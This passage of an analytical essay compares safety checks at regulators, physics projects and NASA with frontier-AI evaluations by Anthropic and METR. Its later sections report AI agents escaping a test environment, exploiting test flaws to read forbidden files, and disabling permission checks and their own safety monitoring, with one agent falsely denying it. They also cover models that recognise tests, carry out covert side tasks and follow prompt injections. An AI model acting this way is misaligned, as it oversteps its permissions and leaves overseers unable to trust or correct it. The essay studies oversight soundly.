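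But the record is weaker evidence for the system that approved the MAX. The figure of one death excludes both MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes. Training, maintenance and air traffic control all contributed to the improvement. Airliners fly for decades, and the FAA adopted its current, broader form of delegation only between 2005 and 2009, so many of the planes behind this record were approved under an earlier system. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the current system, and regulators grounded both, the 787 in 2013 because of battery fires. The House committee did not examine other manufacturers, so these two cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

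The 510(k) route also looks better when we count the devices that weren't recalled. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues identified 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA said could cause serious harm or death. Eighty of these had come through 510(k) and 21 through full approval. But around that time, about 30 devices reached the market through 510(k) for every one that received full approval, so a fully approved device was more likely to face such a recall. The raw count of recalls is therefore a poor argument against 510(k), though the comparison can't show which route checks devices better, because full approval covers the most dangerous kinds, such as replacement heart valves.

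In each of these failures, unlike in many of the successes, something new was accepted partly because of a judgement about something older. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to speed trim. Companies that the rating agencies graded triple-A have very rarely defaulted on their bonds, but the agencies gave the same grade to securities with a short history. The FDA treated a new hip implant as equivalent to its predecessors. Delegation is much safer when a product really is a minor variation on one with a long record, because much of it has already been tested through use.

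This suggests that how much a regulator delegates matters less than which parts it keeps. Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer overlooks 10% of dangerous flaws, and that the regulator's engineers would catch 70% of the overlooked flaws in any work they examined. If they examine everything, 3% of dangerous flaws get through. If they examine a random 13% of the work, about the share of tasks that the FAA still held on the MAX in late 2016, 9.1% get through. If the regulator instead keeps the new and critical parts, so that its 13% contains nine-tenths of the overlooked flaws, 3.7% get through.

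The regulator usually learns from the company which parts those are, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can describe a new feature as an old one. The joint review found it unclear how anyone decided what to show the FAA, whereas other authorities publish guidelines based on how critical or new an item is and on past experience. It judged that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS.

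The employees who do the regulator's work also need to be able to report bad news. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing's procedures also discouraged them from taking problems directly to FAA engineers. The Senate Commerce Committee describes a man who had to test GE engines on the FAA's behalf and also prepare those engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". Representatives in that position may be excellent engineers, but an outsider can learn less from their approval because their employer has made it hard for them to withhold it.

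Regulators also learn at very different speeds whether they were right to delegate. Investigators identified MCAS as a major factor soon after the first crash, but not soon enough to prevent the second. It took years of registry data to show how many of the hip implants were failing. Triple-A mortgage securities performed well while house prices kept rising, whether or not the agencies had rated them competently, and then a great many failed at once. A clean record is therefore good evidence of careful checking only if careless checking would have led to visible failures by now.

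## When institutions did check for catastrophe, how good were the checks?

In most of the cases so far, nobody had properly examined the danger that mattered. But scientists have sometimes asked, before going ahead, whether their project might kill everyone on Earth. An outsider who assumed that someone had checked these projects would have been right, so they are a good test of how good such checks are.

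### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley and discussed whether a fission explosion could set off a fusion bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that either explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. Light nuclei fuse and release energy if they get hot enough. If nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea began to fuse and heated its surroundings enough to keep the fusion going, the reaction might spread around the world. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that a single secret test could have started such a reaction before the project had any public scrutiny.

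Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Further calculations, done at once, convinced the physicists that a runaway reaction was impossible and had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure required. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the theory had no experimental support. When the physicists tested the bomb in July 1945, James Conant, a senior official who was watching, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

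The fullest early version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy through X-rays, which hot electrons give off and which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster than the loss. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value, and the loss still exceeded the heating at every temperature. They called the ratio of loss to heating the "safety factor". It shrank at very high temperatures, which they thought only much larger bombs could produce, and Teller was already hoping to build larger bombs.

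Their conclusion was right. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain. A nuclear astrophysicist quoted in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* says that people in the early test program "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", and that in hindsight these were "pretty good".

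Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticizes the conditions in which they checked it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review of the calculations, and the people doing them wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, and asked a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch.

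It is also unclear what risk the project's leaders would have accepted. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent contacted Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

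As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton did say this and thought a risk of that size was about the most the war effort could justify. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hardly anyone alive then knew the question had come up. The attention and competence premises held at Los Alamos, but the shared-standard premise was based only on the judgement of a few people.

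### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers, also at Los Alamos, had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, so they removed much of the lithium-7. The lithium-7 that remained released more energy than the lithium-6. The designers were some of the best physicists in the world and knew the stakes were high. According to Ord, they had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere. He thinks we should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the atmospheric calculation, and doubts that it met this standard.

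The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier atmosphere calculation, which only had to show that one rate was higher than another and could tolerate fairly large errors. The Bravo team wanted an accurate prediction, which any sizeable mistake would spoil. But pessimistic numbers protect only against errors in the reactions that someone has thought to include, and the Bravo team left one out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a similar weakness when they wrote that the atmosphere might conceivably burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and that further work was highly desirable.

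### Strange matter and the Moon

In 1999 newspaper reporters asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might destroy the Earth. It was about to smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. If a strangelet could be long-lived and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet.

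Two groups of physicists, one writing for Brookhaven and the other led from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. They also argued from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that cause similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and if such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer be there. The CERN group argued instead that strangelets made in space would end up inside stars and make them explode more often than astronomers observe. The group concluded that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

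Kent mainly criticizes the use of the word "safe". With six billion people alive at the time, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. The Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000. In its first draft, the group wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". It later lowered the figure to 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. British policy on radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of some accidents that might kill about five people below one in a million. Kent calculates that the same policy, scaled up to the whole population, would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

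The leader of the CERN group told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A better reply, which Kent himself stresses, is that the physicists had calculated upper bounds on the risk, and the actual risk could be far lower. If current theory is correct, it is zero. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) also warns that flaws in the two analyses don't imply that the collider was likely to destroy the Earth. But someone who relies on the bound without the theory has to be willing to accept a risk that high.

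In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses why the Brookhaven group was comfortable with a risk of 1 in 10,000. If RHIC were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, then on their figures cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that would be about e^(−10,000), which is practically zero, so its survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. Its survival therefore doesn't rule out a risk of that size.

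After Kent raised his objections, the Brookhaven group removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They said the theoretical arguments were compelling by themselves. As Kent understands it, though, the US government had authorized the collider partly on the strength of the first draft, and he knows of no attempt to get new approval. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to the first draft.

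In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's own, much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), had a safety review in 2003 and another just before it started. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with energies equivalent to the LHC's or higher have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of the whole experiment about a hundred thousand times, and the Sun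 about a billion times.

Cosmic rays hit a target that is almost at rest, so anything they create keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, but two beams that collide head-on can create something slow enough to stay. This difference matters for microscopic black holes, which the LHC could produce according to some speculative theories.

The physicists answered that such black holes should evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, most of them would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of them made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars (white dwarfs and neutron stars) would have caught them instead. The black holes would then have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers still see such stars. This last argument doesn't depend on the theory that black holes evaporate, which no experiment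 has directly confirmed.

For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use results from RHIC, where collisions had behaved like a furnace at over a trillion degrees. They compared the chance of a strangelet forming there to that of an ice cube forming in a furnace, and proposed to test this account on the LHC's first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei. The review was weakest on independence, because CERN's management commissioned it and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

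### When the safety argument may be wrong

A report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument being sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

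Suppose the report's figure, *P*(*X* | *A*), is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

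A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The CERN group's argument about strangelets and stars took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, while the calculated risk was two in a billion per year.

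The mistake could be in the calculation, the model or the theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is one in a billion, extra uncertainty can raise it far more than lower it, because there is almost no room below that figure. They also respond to the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world.

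The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. The risk if the argument were flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they say that nobody had given a good reason to put it that low. I think they are too demanding. A bad argument that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and RHIC's safety report had a real gap, but there was no sign that the collider was unsafe. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall figure in the first example would be about two in a billion, barely different from the report's. It therefore matters a great deal whether there is an independent reason to suspect danger.

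A second argument can also help, as long as it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and are fully independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls back to about two in a billion. If one in ten of the first argument's flaws would also invalidate the second, the risk is about one in ten million. This is why the LHC review's layers give more assurance than a single longer argument would, although Kent warned in the case of RHIC that the evidence from astronomy rests partly on the same physics as the theory.

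Very small probability estimates are therefore less reassuring than they seem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the 2008 review, spoke at an Oxford conference of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the physicists had missed something, and a one-in-a-billion chance that it would be fatal, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but is 10²² times Mangano's figure.

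### Challenger and the safe flights before it

The physicists in these cases were assessing something that had never happened. Engineers more often have past experience to draw on, but experience without a disaster can mislead them.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

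Engineers had documented damage to O-rings on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision, called what happened next the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a departure from safety norms as normal because nothing terrible follows. Barkett and colleagues recount that NASA took each shuttle's return as further confirmation that the damage was acceptable. In time the burden of proof reversed, and engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Vaughan thought the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe. So responsiveness can fail even in an institution that would have stopped if it had recognized the danger.

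The shuttle had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. By the usual 95% standard, a run of *n* successes rules out only those failure rates at which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out, *p*, solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. It is about 12% for 24 flights and about 3% for 100 trials. At a failure rate of 1%, a run of 100 successes would happen 37% of the time, the same odds as the Moon had. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. US airlines make that many flights in about four months, but very few other technologies come close.

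This calculation also assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones. No shuttle had ever launched in such cold weather, so the 24 flights were even weaker evidence about that morning than the 12% figure indicates. The record wasn't clean either, because O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, and that is evidence of danger even when the crew returns safely.

### Does the same thing happen in AI?

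A new AI model often differs in important ways from those released before it, since developers build it to do things that earlier models couldn't. Suppose that a certain kind of disaster requires more hacking skill than any released model has had. A hundred past releases would then have avoided that disaster whether or not the next model could cause it, so their record is no evidence either way about the next model (a likelihood ratio of 1). It is still good evidence about the harms that those hundred models could have caused.

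Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the pressures that led to the *Challenger* disaster. When a model passes its tests and nothing goes wrong after release, people take this as proof that the model and the tests are good, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. They also describe commercial pressure, bad news that doesn't reach the people who decide, and overseers who depend on the industry. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. They recommend treating past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring new evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

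In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes and endorses an essay by Johann Rehberger, who makes a narrower claim, about security. AI systems that read emails or web pages can fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text and the model follows them. Companies still drop human oversight and let these systems take consequential actions because "it worked last time". Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The 3/*n* rule is even less useful here than for rockets, because a year without a successful attack may mean only that no skilled attacker has tried yet.

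Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove normalization is happening at AI companies now, because the full evidence of it only appears after a disaster. Researchers resigning in protest and companies rewriting their safety policies are consistent with a slide towards disaster, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To tell which is happening, they suggest checking whether the policies change in response to new safety findings or to what competitors do. They also acknowledge that AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did, though awareness may not be enough.

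An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a warning. Some warnings are clear enough, such as the escape of OpenAI agents from a test environment in July 2026. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the *Challenger* engineers' probabilities were more objective than those of AI's critics only as a matter of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either. Anyone deciding about a new technology must work with rough expert judgement.

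### What the better checks had in common

The LHC review was the best of these checks, mainly because the whole argument was public and much of the evidence came from nature. Anyone with the training could look for a missing step, and the existence of white dwarfs and neutron stars didn't depend on the theory of black holes being right. The RHIC reviews were weaker, but they were also public, which allowed Kent and later Tegmark and Bostrom to find the problems. At Los Alamos in 1945, the argument was secret, so nobody outside the project could object to it. The physicists got the right answer, but an outsider would have had little reason to be confident of that.

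Publication works best if people can still act on the criticism. Kent proposed that scientists and the public agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone designs a risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment join the debate. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another argues that there is a danger, with repeated rounds of criticism between them. Brookhaven's reviewers fixed their mistakes when outsiders pointed them out, but the experiment had already been approved.

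AI developers can also publish their safety analyses and invite outside criticism, but they have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because frontier AI models don't occur in nature. A convincing case that a new model is safe therefore has to depend much more on tests that people run.

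## What have developers and outside evaluators checked about frontier AI?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for its new model, Claude Fable 5.1. The company's staff had tested the model on tasks ranging from helping with biological weapons to office work. Outsiders can see from the card much of how the test results led to the decision to release the model.

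### One model from test to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Anthropic's safety framework sets two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher level if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

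The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that could get past screening at companies that make DNA to order, and met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this last test is very informative and plans to drop it.

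Human experts were less impressed. Biologists who tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for matching a world-leading expert.

In another exercise, five teams that each included a biologist and an AI specialist had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is some evidence against the view that the model can't replace scarce expertise, though five teams are too few to settle the question. Anthropic replies that the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic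 judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Anthropic decided to treat the model as having reached the lower level but not the higher one, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this. It released the model with added safeguards, including classifiers (AI filters that monitor conversations in real time), rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. It also restricted some biology research that could be used for good or harm, even though it thought the model fell short of the higher level. A worrying test result therefore mostly affected which safeguards came with the model, so an outsider's confidence in the release should depend heavily on how well those safeguards work.

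Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and made the final decision. It says outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. The outside testers it lists include METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States.

The system card also reports some unflattering results. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic's monitoring caught it getting around safety filters, or starting helper agents with their permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, though 0.01% of ten million responses is still a thousand. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Including these results is a reason to give the rest of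 the card more credit, because a company that wanted only good publicity would have left them out.

### Risks that are hard to test

Of the dangerous capabilities in the card, biology and hacking get the most thorough testing, and manipulation gets much less. In a test of whether the model could run influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and models now score too near the top of the test for it to be informative. These are fair criticisms of the test, but Anthropic released the model without settling whether it could run such campaigns.

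The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have also saturated, and that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low" with noticeably less conviction.

Misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is harder still to test. A model can't easily fake knowledge of virology, but it may behave well in a test only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing secret side tasks without detection.

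Suppose a model would do something seriously harmful in one out of 1,000 real tasks, and its developer runs 3,000 tests and sees nothing wrong. If the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, this clean result has only a 5% chance. It is about 20 times as likely from a safe model as from this one, so it is strong evidence of safety. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 300 can reveal the problem. The chance of a clean result is then 74%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 1.35. The developer would need 30,000 tests for evidence as strong as it thought it had, and no number of tests would be enough if the model recognised all of them.

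In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### What the checks missed

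By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

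On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. These cases are worrying even if they did no damage, because a developer with weaker monitoring will catch fewer later incidents.

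Nineteen cases may be a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents did in those months, and a company that hid its incidents would look safer than one that published them. Still, whatever testing OpenAI had done by then didn't prevent these incidents, and the Medicare case shows that outsiders may not learn of an incident until months later.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs if all three came from those runs. The office of US congressman Greg Casar wasn't satisfied with the company's answers and sent a follow-up letter. It asked which models and period the review covered, whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents, and how close one of its models had come to obtaining money. Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment,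 from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it rated the risk in February, and later changed that rating for the worse. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the extra risk may have been small. But Anthropic's case for releasing models that might help with weapons relies on those filters, and nobody there had checked during that time that they were on everywhere.

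### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic also tracks how much AI speeds up its own research. If AI makes each new generation of AI arrive faster, there is less time to test it and build safeguards. In the September system card, Anthropic said it hadn't seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. This was one of its two reasons for thinking the model hadn't crossed the threshold for this risk.

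METR spent eleven weeks examining this question, from August to late October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented".

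METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

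METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would account for a speed-up by a factor of roughly 1.8, slightly below the threshold of 2 in Anthropic's test. The estimates are uncertain enough that the company could be above or below that threshold.

The wording of Anthropic's August report therefore matters. The published version described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers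 more than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, but it implied a margin that the company's own numbers hardly supported.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed by November. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

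METR had criticised the same part of Anthropic's reporting before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and how it divided up the questions.

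METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable when the subject is how to make AI research go faster, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of examining that evidence.

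### How independent are the evaluators?

METR is easier to trust than the rating agencies that took fees from the companies whose securities they rated. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. It has also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and this is good evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever it examines.

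But Anthropic decides what METR can see and has some control over what it can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR may also tell readers when a company has redacted something and whether its findings depend on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers tell whether a report is missing something important.

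In October Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them work in the company's offices with its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator that meets Anthropic's conditions still needs the company's permission to work, and one that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its criticism. There is no sign that METR has done this, but outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator decides not to make.

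There are also few evaluators, and they work for many of the same companies. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. SecureBio helped develop all three automated tests that Anthropic used for known biological weapons. If either organisation's methods fail to detect a danger, several apparently separate checks could miss it.

More access won't fix this by itself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. An accountant can check whether a company has the cash it reports, but a claim that "the risk is low" is much harder to check when nobody has agreed how to measure the risk.

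### Grades for the companies

The evidence so far comes mostly from Anthropic, which publishes more than most developers. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems, collected evidence under 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, weighing the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

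Anthropic came first overall and led in five areas. OpenAI came second and led in risk assessment because it ran broader tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Google DeepMind was third and Meta fourth. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed, with Mistral last. Most companies got a D or worse for existential safety, which concerns plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity, and none got better than a C-.

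The institute and some of its reviewers have long warned about AI, so people who disagree with them about the danger may find the grades too harsh. The panel also rewarded transparency, so a secretive company with excellent tests would get poor grades. This is less of a flaw for outsiders, who can't easily rely on tests they can't see. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before METR's autumn work and most of this year's disclosures about incidents.

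The differences between companies matter more than the exact grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model, and the three Chinese companies have no published safety framework at all. A release by one of these companies is therefore weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable than a release by Anthropic. Even at the leading companies, it is not always clear who can stop a release. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its internal safety group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The reviewers also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

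### Do companies act on what the evaluators find?

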